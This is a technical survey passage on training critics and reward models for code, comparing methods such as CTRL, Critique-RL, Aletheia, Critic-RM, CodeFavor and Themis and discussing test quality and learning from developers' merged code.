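The starting share doesn't appear in this formula, so with the simulated weak critic (a = 0.7, b = 0.15), the share of correct programs levels off at 33% however good the first programs are. If half of a team's programs were already correct, revising them repeatedly with that critic would lower the share toward 33%.

In one round on CodeContests, revision with the trained critic kept about 89% of correct programs correct and fixed about 5.1% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, as the formula assumes, pass@1 would reach about 17.8% after three rounds, 22% after five and 32% in the limit. The measured figures were 15.15% after three rounds and 16.24% after five. Gains probably level off sooner than predicted because early rounds fix the easier programs and leave the harder ones. Revision also stops when the critic declares a program correct, so a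 wrong program that it accepts is not revised again.

### Where CTRL's problems and tests came from

CTRL trains on 18,820 problems that people wrote for programming sites. The problems come from the dataset described in *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023). Contestants wrote most of the solutions, and the full dataset had about 1.5 million correct ones, or 58 per problem, after duplicates were removed.

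The tests come from more mixed sources. Programming sites keep most of their tests hidden, and many problems in an older collection that TACO absorbed had only the one or two examples in the problem description. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write additional inputs. They ran 30 verified solutions on each input and kept it only if the solutions agreed on the output. Many of the test inputs thus came from a model, but the expected outputs came from verified programs, mostly written by people.

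The reward needs only runnable tests for each problem, so the researchers could use this earlier work to judge as many critiques as their computing power allowed.

### Why a successful revision doesn't teach a good verdict

Reinforcement learning hardly improved CTRL's discrimination, and later work suggests the reward is the reason. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied critics that learn from revised answers. One model answers, the critic responds, and the first model revises. The main experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, which serve the same purpose as tests.

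They tried several rewards on a small model. Rewarding the critic for each correct revised answer made it too cautious, so the reviser kept more of its right answers but corrected few of its wrong ones. Another reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, so the reviser corrected more wrong answers but also abandoned more right ones. In each case the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

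The critic's verdict affects the reward only when it changes what the reviser does. If the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer but the reviser fails again, the critic gets a reward of 0, the same as if it had approved the answer. If the critic objects to a right answer and the reviser ignores the objection, the critic gets a reward of 1, the same as if it had given the right verdict.

Xi and colleagues fix this by rewarding the verdict directly. In the first stage of training, the critic earns 1 when its verdict matches the known answer and 0 when it doesn't. In the second stage it earns

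$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dis}}$$

where r_refine is 1 for a correct revised answer and r_dis is 1 for a correct verdict. A critic that rightly rejects an answer now earns 0.2 even if the revision fails. A penalty also keeps the critic close to its first-stage version, so that it doesn't lose the discrimination it has learned.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA). The first number is the share of correct final answers, and the second is the share of correct verdicts.

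| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% / – | 75.7% / – | 63.4% / – |
| CTRL's method | 53.9% / 71.4% | 81.4% / 83.4% | 65.0% / 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% / 85.2% | 87.7% / 90.4% | 65.8% / 78.1% |

The verdicts improved by 6 to 14 points over CTRL's method. Final answers improved too, though by less than a point on AQuA. Including the verdict in the reward seems to matter more than training in two stages. The 3-billion-parameter critic trained without the first stage gave correct verdicts on MATH 79.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the full method and 69.3% for CTRL's.

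It is unclear how much of this carries over to code, because Xi and colleagues applied CTRL's method to mathematics, with models much smaller than the original 32-billion-parameter critic. But CTRL's own results on code fit the same pattern, with much better revisions and almost unchanged verdicts.

### Rewarding the verdict alone

If tests have already labelled a program, researchers can skip the revision and reward the critic only for a correct verdict. This takes less compute, because it doesn't require generating and running a new program for each critique, and it gives a less noisy signal. But the reward no longer depends on whether the explanation would help anyone.

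Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this reward in *Critique-Coder* to improve a model that writes code. They thought practice in judging programs might make the model more careful when writing them. They converted some of a set of programming problems into judging exercises, in which the model read another model's program and decided whether it was correct. The rest were ordinary coding exercises, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, across coding benchmarks.

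| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| Coding exercises only | 45.7 |
| 20% judging exercises | 47.2 |
| 50% judging exercises | 46.2 |
| Judging exercises only | 44.5 |

A modest share of judging exercises helped, but training on them alone left the model slightly worse at coding than no training. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the model shifted towards analysing programs instead of writing them. The differences are small. The researchers also used the LiveCodeBench benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep, and this inflates the scores on it. Excluding LiveCodeBench, the 20% mixture beats training on coding exercises alone by 1.2 points instead of 1.5.

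The trained model couldn't reliably judge its own finished programs. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs per problem and 64 critiques of each, then picked the program with the most favourable verdicts. Choosing programs this way didn't improve its score. They suggest that practice at judging programs helps the model while it is still reasoning towards an answer.

Models can learn to compare finished programs when the training concentrates on that skill. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, gave critics lists of two to five programs for the same problem, exactly one of them correct, and rewarded them for naming the correct one. The four list lengths were equally common, so a critic that guessed would be right in

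$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 32\%$$

of cases. The wrong programs in the training lists passed at most half of their tests. The researchers then tested three sizes of critic on problems they had held out of training:

| Test lists | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: same kind as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
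| Programs from stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Programs with misleading changes | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Hard: wrong programs pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The misleading changes included comments that labeled a wrong program as correct or as the contest's official solution. The largest critic was mostly robust to these, and it also performed well on programs from stronger models. Its accuracy fell much further when the wrong programs were nearly right. This is a serious weakness because people most need a critic for subtle faults, since a program with an obvious fault will usually fail the first test anyone runs.

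These percentages also come from an easier task than ordinary review, because the critic can rely on exactly one program being correct. A reviewer reading a single program doesn't have that information. The hard lists came from only 137 problems, so the 66.8% is less certain than the paper's margin of 0.7 points suggests.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that long reasoning mattered most for the largest critic. Its average across the tests was 80.5% when it could write up to 16,384 tokens in training and 62.7% when the limit was 4,096. Training it only on its correct choices lowered the average to 67.2%. Training it with DPO on a fixed set of examples gave 73.9%, but on the hard lists DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning.

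The same reward can train critics of coding agents. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the full record of an agent's work on a software issue and predict whether the result passed its tests. They first fine-tuned it on 10,390 records, 8.7% of the training data, with explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. They then trained it on the remaining records, which had only test results, rewarding a correct verdict with +1 and a wrong one with −1.

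The critic's accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after fine-tuning and to 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of the agents' attempts in the test succeeded, so a critic that always predicted success would also have scored 66%. The final version caught 64% of the failed attempts and wrongly rejected about 15% of the successful ones. Hu and Chong left evaluation of the written explanations for later work. A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as the hardware reviewers in Mahmud's study often did, and this reward would not discourage that.

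### Training the coder and the critic together

A critic's training can become outdated as the model it reviews improves and starts making different mistakes. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) addresses this by training the coder and the critic together. Each is a small set of parameters added to the same underlying model. For each task, the coder writes eight programs, the sandbox tests them, and both the coder and the critic learn from the results.

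The critic first trains on a few thousand examples, some with critiques from a stronger model. It then learns to predict whether each program passes, to score passing programs clearly above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong output.

The critic's scores also affect what the coder learns. Ordinary GRPO gives every failing program in a group the same advantage, even if one is a single character from correct and another is nonsense. Cao and He adjust the advantage to

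$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + 0.5\,\rho\,S_i$$

where A_i comes from the tests, S_i is the critic's score for the program relative to the group, and ρ measures how well the critic's ranking agrees with the test results, from −1 to 1.

In a group of four programs where only the first passes the tests, a critic might give scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The tests alone give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The critic's ranking agrees fairly well with the tests (ρ ≈ 0.77), and the adjusted advantages are 2.32, −0.51, −0.77 and −1.04. Among the three failed programs, training now discourages those with higher critic scores less. If the critic's scores had no relation to the test results, ρ would be about zero and the coder would learn from the tests alone.

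This safeguard has a drawback when all eight programs fail. The test results then provide no ranking to compare with the critic's, so the formula provides no basis for trusting the critic's scores. The critic can therefore refine the signal from the tests but can't replace it on the hardest tasks, where the coder gets no signal at all.

With Qwen3-8B, the method raised the average score on six coding benchmarks to 48.3%, from 44.9% for a coder trained on test results alone. On 300 real software issues, the rate rose from 14.6% to 18.3%. Removing the critic's part of the advantage lowered the averages to 45.2% and 15.0%, so most of the gain depended on it. The benchmark scores are labeled pass@1 in the paper, but they match the scores it reports when each system may run eight programs per task. They can fairly be used to compare the paper's methods with one another, but not with CTRL's pass@1,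 for which the critic and reviser had no access to the tests.

The critic rated a passing program above a failing one 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for an untrained critic. Its diagnoses are coarse. For the summing function, a correct diagnosis would only have to say that the output is wrong, without mentioning zeros or negative numbers.

### When tests are missing or weak

All these methods need runnable tests for every training example. Cao and He say their method can't learn from refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) or documentation without some substitute for tests. Even for bug fixes, a project may have no test for the behaviour that went wrong.

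Models can write some of the missing tests. *ExecCritic* (2026), a separate project with a very similar name, trains a model to turn a description of a software issue into a test. The model receives a reward only if the test fails on the faulty version of the project and passes on the repaired one. The reward is larger when the test better separates correct repair attempts from incorrect ones. This training still needs examples for which someone has already supplied a working fix.

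Weak tests are harder to notice than missing ones because the training appears to work. They do the most damage on hard problems, where few revised programs are correct. Suppose that 12% of revised programs are correct, roughly CTRL's result on CodeContests, and that the tests wrongly accept 5% of the rest. These false passes make up 4.4% of all programs, so more than a quarter of the rewards go to critiques that led to a wrong program.

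Real test suites can be much weaker than that. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on a collection with an average of about 20 tests per problem, where as many as 60% of the solutions that passed were wrong. With more than 200 tests per problem, the figure fell to about 4%. CTRL's problems came from TACO's training set, which averages about 52 tests per problem.

The number of tests isn't a reliable guide to their quality. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) started from a collection with about 100 tests per problem and found that many were nearly alike. Its replacement has about 200 tests per problem, with more variety, and accepts fewer wrong programs. In *CodeHacker* (2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues found about 6,000 submitted programs in the same collection whose test results contradicted their known labels. They built an agent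 that reads a program, looks for a weakness and constructs an input to expose it. People had to write or repair the checking tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for the hardest problems.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *CodeContests+* (2025) explains that automatically generated tests sometimes break a contest problem's limits on what the input may contain. A correct program may then fail on an input it never had to handle, and a critic would lose its reward for good advice. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to revise code over several turns, reports that reinforcement learning was very sensitive to such noise in TACO. It kept a problem only if at least one of up to 16 reference solutions passed every test. This filter removes problems with impossible tests, but not those with tests that are too easy.

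Researchers sometimes loosen the standard on purpose. Ruan and colleagues dropped long test inputs to save time, and labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of the remaining tests, so that a good program wouldn't be marked wrong because of a few slow tests. But if only one test in ten for the summing function contained a zero or a negative number, the faulty version would pass 90% of them. Training would then reward the critic for calling the function correct, and withhold the reward if it found the bug.

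### Qualities that tests don't measure

A program can pass good tests and still be insecure. For example, CriticGPT found a flaw in ChatGPT's check for files in `/safedir` that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. Unless the tests include a path such as `/safedir_old`, a critique that warns about the flaw gets no more reward than one that doesn't. Someone who knows about the flaw can write a test for it, but that person has already found the problem the critic is meant to find.

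Speed is a partial exception, because contest problems set time limits. Even so, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs that timed out rose from 10.5% to 16.6% after revision with the CTRL critic. More programs passed overall, so the critic's advice still earned a higher reward despite the slower code.

Test results don't measure readability. If two revised programs pass the same tests, their critiques earn the same reward, even if one program is clear and the other is hard to maintain. Developers who want a critic to prefer clear code need another source of judgement, such as a reward model that scores several qualities separately or a record of which comments programmers acted on.

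## Reward models for code: human preference labels and synthetic ones

A reward model can learn to favour clearer, faster or safer programs from preference pairs, in which one program is labelled as better than the other. In the original form of RLHF, people choose the better program. For code, researchers have also chosen it using models, measurements and commits, which are the changes programmers save to a project.

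### How a reward model learns from a pair

A reward model r reads a task x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 with the same shape as the Elo formula, turns two scores into the probability that the first answer is the better one:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y₊ is the answer labelled better and y₋ is the other one. Training adjusts the model to minimise the pairwise loss, averaged over all the pairs:

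$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the corrected summing function and 0.4 to the faulty one. The difference of 0.8 means the model assigns a 69% chance that the corrected version is better, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. A lead of 3 points for the corrected version would reduce the loss to 0.05. But if that pair were labelled wrongly, the loss would be 3.05, so wrong labels increase the loss most where the model is confidently right.

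The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 6.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score.

A critique c can go into the reward model's input, directly after the answer y, so that the model computes r(x, [y; c]) instead of r(x, y). For the faulty function, the critique would be that the code adds the three smallest numbers without removing zeros and negatives. This gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer from the code, but a false critique can make the score wrong. The critic also has to write a critique of every new answer the reward model scores.

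### Adding model-written critiques to human labels

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested synthetic critiques on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, one annotator had chosen the better answer. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer separately, without seeing the annotator's choice. The researchers compared six models as critics and built reward models from three starting models.

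The reward models were tested on RewardBench, a general collection of preference pairs. Its Reasoning category has 1,431 pairs, of which roughly two-thirds are code and the rest mathematics. The table shows how often the models preferred the right answer in that category.

| Who wrote the critiques | Llama 2, 7B | Command, 35B | Command R, 35B, already trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
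| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

Good critiques helped the first two models a great deal. Poor ones could do harm, and the weakest critic left the smallest reward model less accurate than random guessing. Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and all six critics lowered its accuracy in this category.

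The paper's text reports overall RewardBench gains of 16 and 14 points for the first two models with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, but averaging the four categories in its table gives gains of about 8 and 11 points.

To estimate how much human labelling the critiques could save, Ye and colleagues trained other reward models on up to 200,000 pairs without critiques. For reward models built on the 35-billion-parameter Command model, 5,000 pairs with Command R+'s critiques worked about as well as 90,000 without, a ratio of 18 to 1. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, 5,000 pairs worked better than 200,000 without. From this second result, they estimate that one pair with good critiques is worth 40 without.

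That ratio shouldn't be applied to code because it comes from an average over four kinds of task, including ordinary chat. On chat, these reward models chose the wrong answer more often than the right one when trained on only 5,000 pairs. The benefit also depends on the critic. Command R+'s critiques made little difference when the reward models were trained on 200,000 pairs.

In an early experiment, Ye and colleagues also used a small number of human critiques. These gave slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, in line with other early comparisons of human and model critiques.

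### Keeping critiques that agree with people

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, wanted to do without a stronger critic. In their method, Critic-RM, one model (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) writes the critiques and then becomes the reward model:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers average the ten scores and keep a pair only if the answer labelled better has the higher average. A pair with averages of 7.4 and 6.1 stays if the label favours the first answer, and goes if it favours the second.
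3. The model refines the remaining critiques. In one version it rates them and keeps the best two for each answer, and in the other it merges them into summaries.
4. The model trains on the result in two passes.

Step 4 combines a loss for writing critiques, ℓ_c, with the pairwise loss for scoring answers, ℓ_r:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell_c + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_r$$

The weight λ is 1 throughout the first pass, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, and scoring becomes the main objective. Critique writing comes first because training on several critiques of the same answer improves the writing, while a reward model tends to overfit if it sees the same pairs repeatedly.

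The labels came mostly from public collections of human preferences. For mathematics, the researchers generated solutions and labelled them by whether the final answer was correct.

On RewardBench, a standard reward model trained on the same pairs scored 86.4%. Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranked critiques. Most of the gain came from the safety category, which rose by more than ten points.

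Critic-RM brought almost no gain on code. The standard model scored 88.0% on Reasoning and 80.3% on its math half, which implies about 95.7% on the code half if the two count equally. Critic-RM's results for the six programming languages average 95.6% with summaries and 94.7% with ranked critiques. Averaging the reward over 32 critiques of each answer raised these to 97.3% and 96.6%, but this required generating all 32. The code pairs are too easy to show much difference between the models.

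Other tests of code give slightly better results. On the coding part of CrossEval, a harder set of rated answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.4% with summaries and to 73.3% with ranking. That part probably has fewer than 200 pairs, so the difference could be noise. The critiques themselves improved more clearly. On CriticBench's code questions, the untrained Llama model reached an F1 of 84.9 at judging whether answers were correct, and the two versions of Critic-RM reached about 89. A small model that used the critiques to correct answers got 76.9% of its final answers right with the untrained model's critiques and 78.4% to 81.9% with Critic-RM's.

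The reward model became less accurate without the filter in step 2, especially on trick questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that critique quality is essential. But the filter discards the whole pair, so some of the benefit may have come from removing pairs that annotators had mislabelled.

The filter needs a human label for every pair, but Critic-RM may need fewer pairs overall. With a tenth of the labelled data, it outperformed the standard reward model.

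Yu and colleagues also rebuilt Ye and colleagues' method with their own data and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting model scored 87.3% on RewardBench, only 0.9 points above the standard model. This fits the earlier finding that critiques add little to a model that already judges answers well.

### CodeFavor: pairs from commits and from a stronger model

In both methods, annotators still chose the better answer in most pairs. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained models called CodeFavor on pairs from two sources, without paying anyone to label them.

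The first set of preference pairs came from 22,469 Python commits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct read the code before and after each commit, explained the change and decided whether it was a clear improvement. If so, the model wrote a task description, named the quality that had improved, and rewrote both versions to bring out the difference. The post-commit version became the preferred answer. In one example, a programmer had replaced file-format names typed out as text with named constants, and the model labelled the new version as easier to maintain. The model accepted 91.9% of the commits, which gave 20,641 pairs.

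The second source used models throughout. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote programs for 50,661 tasks, and the 70-billion-parameter model criticised each program and revised it if it found a significant weakness. It revised 82.1% of the programs, which produced 41,595 pairs with the revision labelled as better than the original. The method doesn't run either program, so a revision that introduces a bug still gets the better label.

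CodeFavor models take two programs and a criterion, such as security, and pick the program that better meets the criterion, whereas the reward models described so far score each program separately. Some versions write a short explanation before picking.

The researchers tested four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table averages their results for the version that answers with a single letter.

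| Training pairs | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 70.8% | 76.1% |
| Commits | 54.2% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Model revisions | 59.4% | 70.3% | 91.8% |
| Both | 59.0% | 69.6% | 91.4% |

Commits gave the best results on efficiency, and model revisions did better on correctness. There were twice as many revision pairs, though, so the comparison doesn't show that a revision is more useful for training than a commit. The best correctness score was only nine points above guessing.

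The teacher, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, preferred the correct program in only 55.7% of cases, less often than the models trained on its revisions. A model that judges programs poorly can still supply useful pairs if its revisions are usually better than the original code.

Using a stronger model to revise programs helped mainly with efficiency and security. When Liu and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model revise its own programs instead, the resulting CodeFavor model fell from 70.5% to 58.8% on efficiency and from 95.7% to 87.0% on security, but by less than a percentage point on correctness.

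They also removed comments from the revised programs before training. Leaving comments in during both training and testing lowered average accuracy on the three qualities by about four to five points, possibly because a confident comment makes faulty code look right.

### How well programmers choose between programs

To test CodeFavor, Liu and colleagues built a set of program pairs with known answers and also asked people to judge them. They determined which program was correct by running tests, which was faster by counting processor instructions, and which was secure by using a static analyser (a tool that looks for risky patterns without running the code).

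Eighteen software developers labelled the pairs, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so a pair took 23.4 minutes of work. Judgements of efficiency and security took about nine minutes each, and judgements of correctness just under seven.

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
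| Majority of three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Best general model for that quality | 68.9% | 81.2% | 99.5% |
| CodeFavor, 12 billion parameters | 58.8% | 77.8% | 96.6% |
| Pairs the developers left undecided | 19% | 11% | 74% |

The developers were much better than the models at telling which program worked, but worse on the other two criteria. On security, they chose the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the insecure one in about 3%, and called the rest equal. An undecided pair counts as half right, so they lost points on security mostly by seeing no difference rather than by choosing the wrong program.

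Sometimes all three developers made the same mistake. In one pair, they all preferred a program that used Python's `os.popen`, which passes its command to a shell, so an attacker who controls part of the text can add other commands. The other program used `subprocess.run` in a way that avoids the shell. None of the developers reported low confidence for any of the three qualities, so asking annotators how sure they are wouldn't have exposed the problem.

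The models scored 99.5% on security, but these pairs are relatively easy to judge. They contain patterns that a static analyser can recognise, such as an outdated hashing method, and the models' training data includes many warnings about these patterns. A flaw that depends on how several files work together would be a harder test.

People and models made different mistakes about correctness. Models tended to focus on one part of a function and make false claims about it. People overlooked details. In one task, all three developers missed that the program should count only lower-case letters.

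These models date from 2024. The newer models in Farrag's study rarely misjudged similarly short programs, so the developers' lead on correctness has probably disappeared.

Liu and colleagues also asked the developers which of two programs they would rather use overall. They did this for 309 tasks, and only 145 pairs had a usable preference and no conflict among the three annotators. An overall preference is therefore a noisy label for code, even when it comes from experienced people.

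Labels that take this long are expensive. The section on costs covers their price and which kind of label makes better use of a fixed budget, a question from *Human or Synthetic?* (2026).

### Themis: five qualities in eight languages

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models on a much larger and more varied collection, which covers correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

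Training had two stages. The first used about 110,000 general preferences, mostly about helpfulness, some of which came from votes by users of public websites. The second used more than 350,000 pairs of programs:

| Source of the code pairs | Approximate number | What makes one program the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 127,000 | A programmer replaced the other version with it |
| Code-search data | 77,000 | It matches the request, and the other is only similar |
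| Inserted bugs | 55,000 | A model put a bug into the other version |
| Generated security fixes | 38,000 | It repairs a weakness in the other version |
| Mostly programming contests | More than 50,000 | It passes the tests, or runs faster or in less memory |

Paul and colleagues were stricter about commits than Liu and colleagues. They searched for single-file changes, using terms such as "memory leak" and "simplify" to find examples of each quality. Each commit had to belong to a merged pull request and never have been reverted. Several language models then had to agree that the change had one clear purpose. Finally, a model wrote a task that either version of the code could plausibly answer.

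The training loss adds two terms to the pairwise loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_+ - r_-)\;-\;\lambda \log p(y_+ \mid x)\;+\;\mu\,(r_+ + r_-)^2$$

The first added term gives the model continued practice at writing the better program, which helps it retain what it knows about code. The second keeps scores near zero. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 have a squared sum of 2.56, but adding 5 to each raises it to about 135, although the pairwise loss stays the same. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward large scores, but the text describes it as a restraint.)

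Most training examples also include an instruction that names the quality to judge. Without it, a pair in which the faster program is harder to read would give the model conflicting training signals.

Paul and colleagues tested the models on about 8,900 pairs. The table includes two outside models for comparison. Athene is a general reward model, and the model described in *CodeScaler* (2026) was trained on test results.

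| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Themis, 8B, correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Athene, 70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| *CodeScaler*, 8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

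The reward model trained only on correctness assessed correctness well but speed and readability poorly, as did the model trained on test results. A reward model therefore needs training examples of clear code to recognise it.

However, the comparison gives Themis an advantage because its training data resembles the benchmark. About nine in ten of the benchmark's readability and memory pairs came from commits that the researchers selected in the same way as the training data. These commits came from different projects and later dates, so the model hadn't seen the answers. Many of the speed and correctness pairs came from the test portions of collections whose training portions Themis had used.

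In a separate, more even comparison, the researchers collected 40 model-written solutions to each of a set of contest problems and compared the reward models' scores with the solutions' test results. On Python, the rank correlation was 0.44 for both 8-billion-parameter models, so the more varied preferences gave no advantage over test results as training data for judging whether contest programs work.

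Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did poorly on the benchmark. One with 14 billion parameters scored the better program higher only 45.4% of the time. The main reason seems to be that a score written as text has few possible values, so both programs often get the same one. Ye and colleagues saw this when they asked Command R+ to rate answers from 0 to 10. It scored the better answer higher in only 7% of the Reasoning pairs, and in 37% when it wrote a critique first. The reasoning models were not trained on the Themis data, so the benchmark results don't show that critiques are useless to a reward model.

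Training the 8-billion-parameter model without the two added loss terms lowered its average from 89.8% to 87.2%. Dropping the general preferences as well lowered it to 85.1%. In another experiment, training on 50,000 code pairs spread across all the languages gave 85.3%, so the other 300,000 pairs added only about 4.5 points.

These experiments varied the training stages, qualities and languages but not the sources, so they don't show how much the commits contributed compared with the inserted bugs. A team would need to know this before dropping either one.

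### Where the labels still come from people

| | Who or what decided which answer is better | What models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Annotators | The critiques |
| Yu and colleagues | Mostly annotators, with known answers for mathematics | The critiques and a filter |
| CodeFavor, commits | The programmers who made the changes | The task, the criterion, a filter and the final wording of both programs |
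| CodeFavor, revisions | A stronger model | Everything except the original material behind the tasks |
| Themis, code pairs | Programmers for about a third, and otherwise tests, measurements or the way the pair was made | The tasks for the commits, a filter and the inserted bugs |

A commit counts as evidence of human preference because a programmer judged the old code worth replacing and wrote the new code. In Themis, the project also accepted the change and nobody reverted it. The people involved knew the project and often had to work with the new code afterwards, whereas CodeFavor's annotators saw two unfamiliar programs for a few minutes. Themis's training commits date from before March 2019, when coding assistants were rare, so people almost certainly wrote both versions.

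A commit is less direct evidence of preference than an annotator's answer, because it doesn't record which quality the programmer cared about. The new version may be better only for that project, for example because a library had changed. It may also be worse, since reviewers sometimes merge bugs, as CRBugBench showed.

Models then filter these human choices before a reward model learns from them. Critic-RM discards a model's judgement when it conflicts with the human label, but CodeFavor and Themis discard a human choice when a model finds no clear improvement in it. For example, CodeFavor's filter rejected a programmer's commit that let a program keep running when an optional package was missing, because the model rated the change as minor.

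## Learning from what developers accept and keep

Developers who use coding agents judge code as part of their work. They merge or close pull requests, keep some of an agent's lines and delete others, complain that the agent misunderstood, or give review comments a thumbs-down. The commits used for CodeFavor and Themis were one record of such judgements. Other records are often just as indirect, so researchers have to infer what each action implies about the code.

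### Counting the lines that survive

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on records from OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They divided each conversation into segments, which start with a user's request and end when the agent declares the work finished. They then looked for two signs of success. The first was whether the project merged the pull request that the segment contributed to. The second was code survival, the share of the segment's lines that remain in the merged change. If C_i is the set of commits made during segment s_i, then

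$$\text{survival}(s_i) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the merged change}}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{all lines of } c}$$

Suppose an agent writes the faulty three-line summing function and commits it. The user replies that the function should ignore zeros and negatives. In a second segment, the agent replaces the last two lines with one correct line, and the project merges the result. Only the `def` line remains from the first segment, so that segment's survival is 1/3, while the second segment's is 1. A merge label would count both segments as successes.

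Survival gives credit more precisely, but it can still misjudge code. The researchers match lines by their text, so renaming a variable lowers the score of code that worked. Code with a bug also keeps a perfect score if nobody notices the bug.

The measure also doesn't cover what happens to code after it is merged. Following code for longer would give bugs more time to surface, but the results are hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines after merging and compared 88 ways of analysing them. In 15 of 22 analyses, code by Devin, an autonomous agent, was modified sooner than human code. That fell to 3 of 22 after adjusting for lines in the same project often changing together, and comparisons within projects found no difference. A critic trained to predict how long code lasts might therefore learn which projects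 change their code often.

### Labels for the rest of the work

Wang and colleagues had 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations, but only 4% had a survival label and 6% a merge label. A survival label requires matching a segment to particular commits, and the researchers left ambiguous cases unlabelled.

To learn from the other segments, they had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label each one for 24 behaviours. Thirteen are mistakes by the agent, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's reply, such as whether it contains a correction or a request to undo the work. The other two are technical failures, such as a network outage. Models proposed the behaviours after reading sample conversations, and human experts then merged, split and defined them. When labelling, o3 wasn't shown whether the project merged the code or how much of it survived.

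The critic is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict both o3's labels and, where available, the outcome. It gives a score and a list of likely problems, not a written critique. It takes about a second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

The researchers checked whether the behaviours were related to success. The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when o3 reported a behaviour.

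| Behaviour | SWE-bench tests | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete code | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −1 |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | −25 | −5 |
| Repeated the same failed action | −20 | +6 |
| User asked to undo work | – | −13 |

The behaviours were closely related to failing tests, but most had little connection with what people kept. Agents that repeated failed actions had slightly better outcomes in real work. They may do this more often on jobs that users are determined to finish, or o3 may have counted harmless repetition. User frustration made a difference of only one point, less than one would expect.

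### Whether real outcomes make a better critic

Wang and colleagues used AUC, as in the tests of Java bug detectors, to measure how often the critics scored successful segments above unsuccessful ones.

They also tested whether the critics could pick a working solution from eight attempts at the same SWE-bench Verified issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The table's last column covers the 148 issues where some attempts passed the tests and others failed.

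| What the critic learned to predict | AUC on real outcomes | Chosen attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
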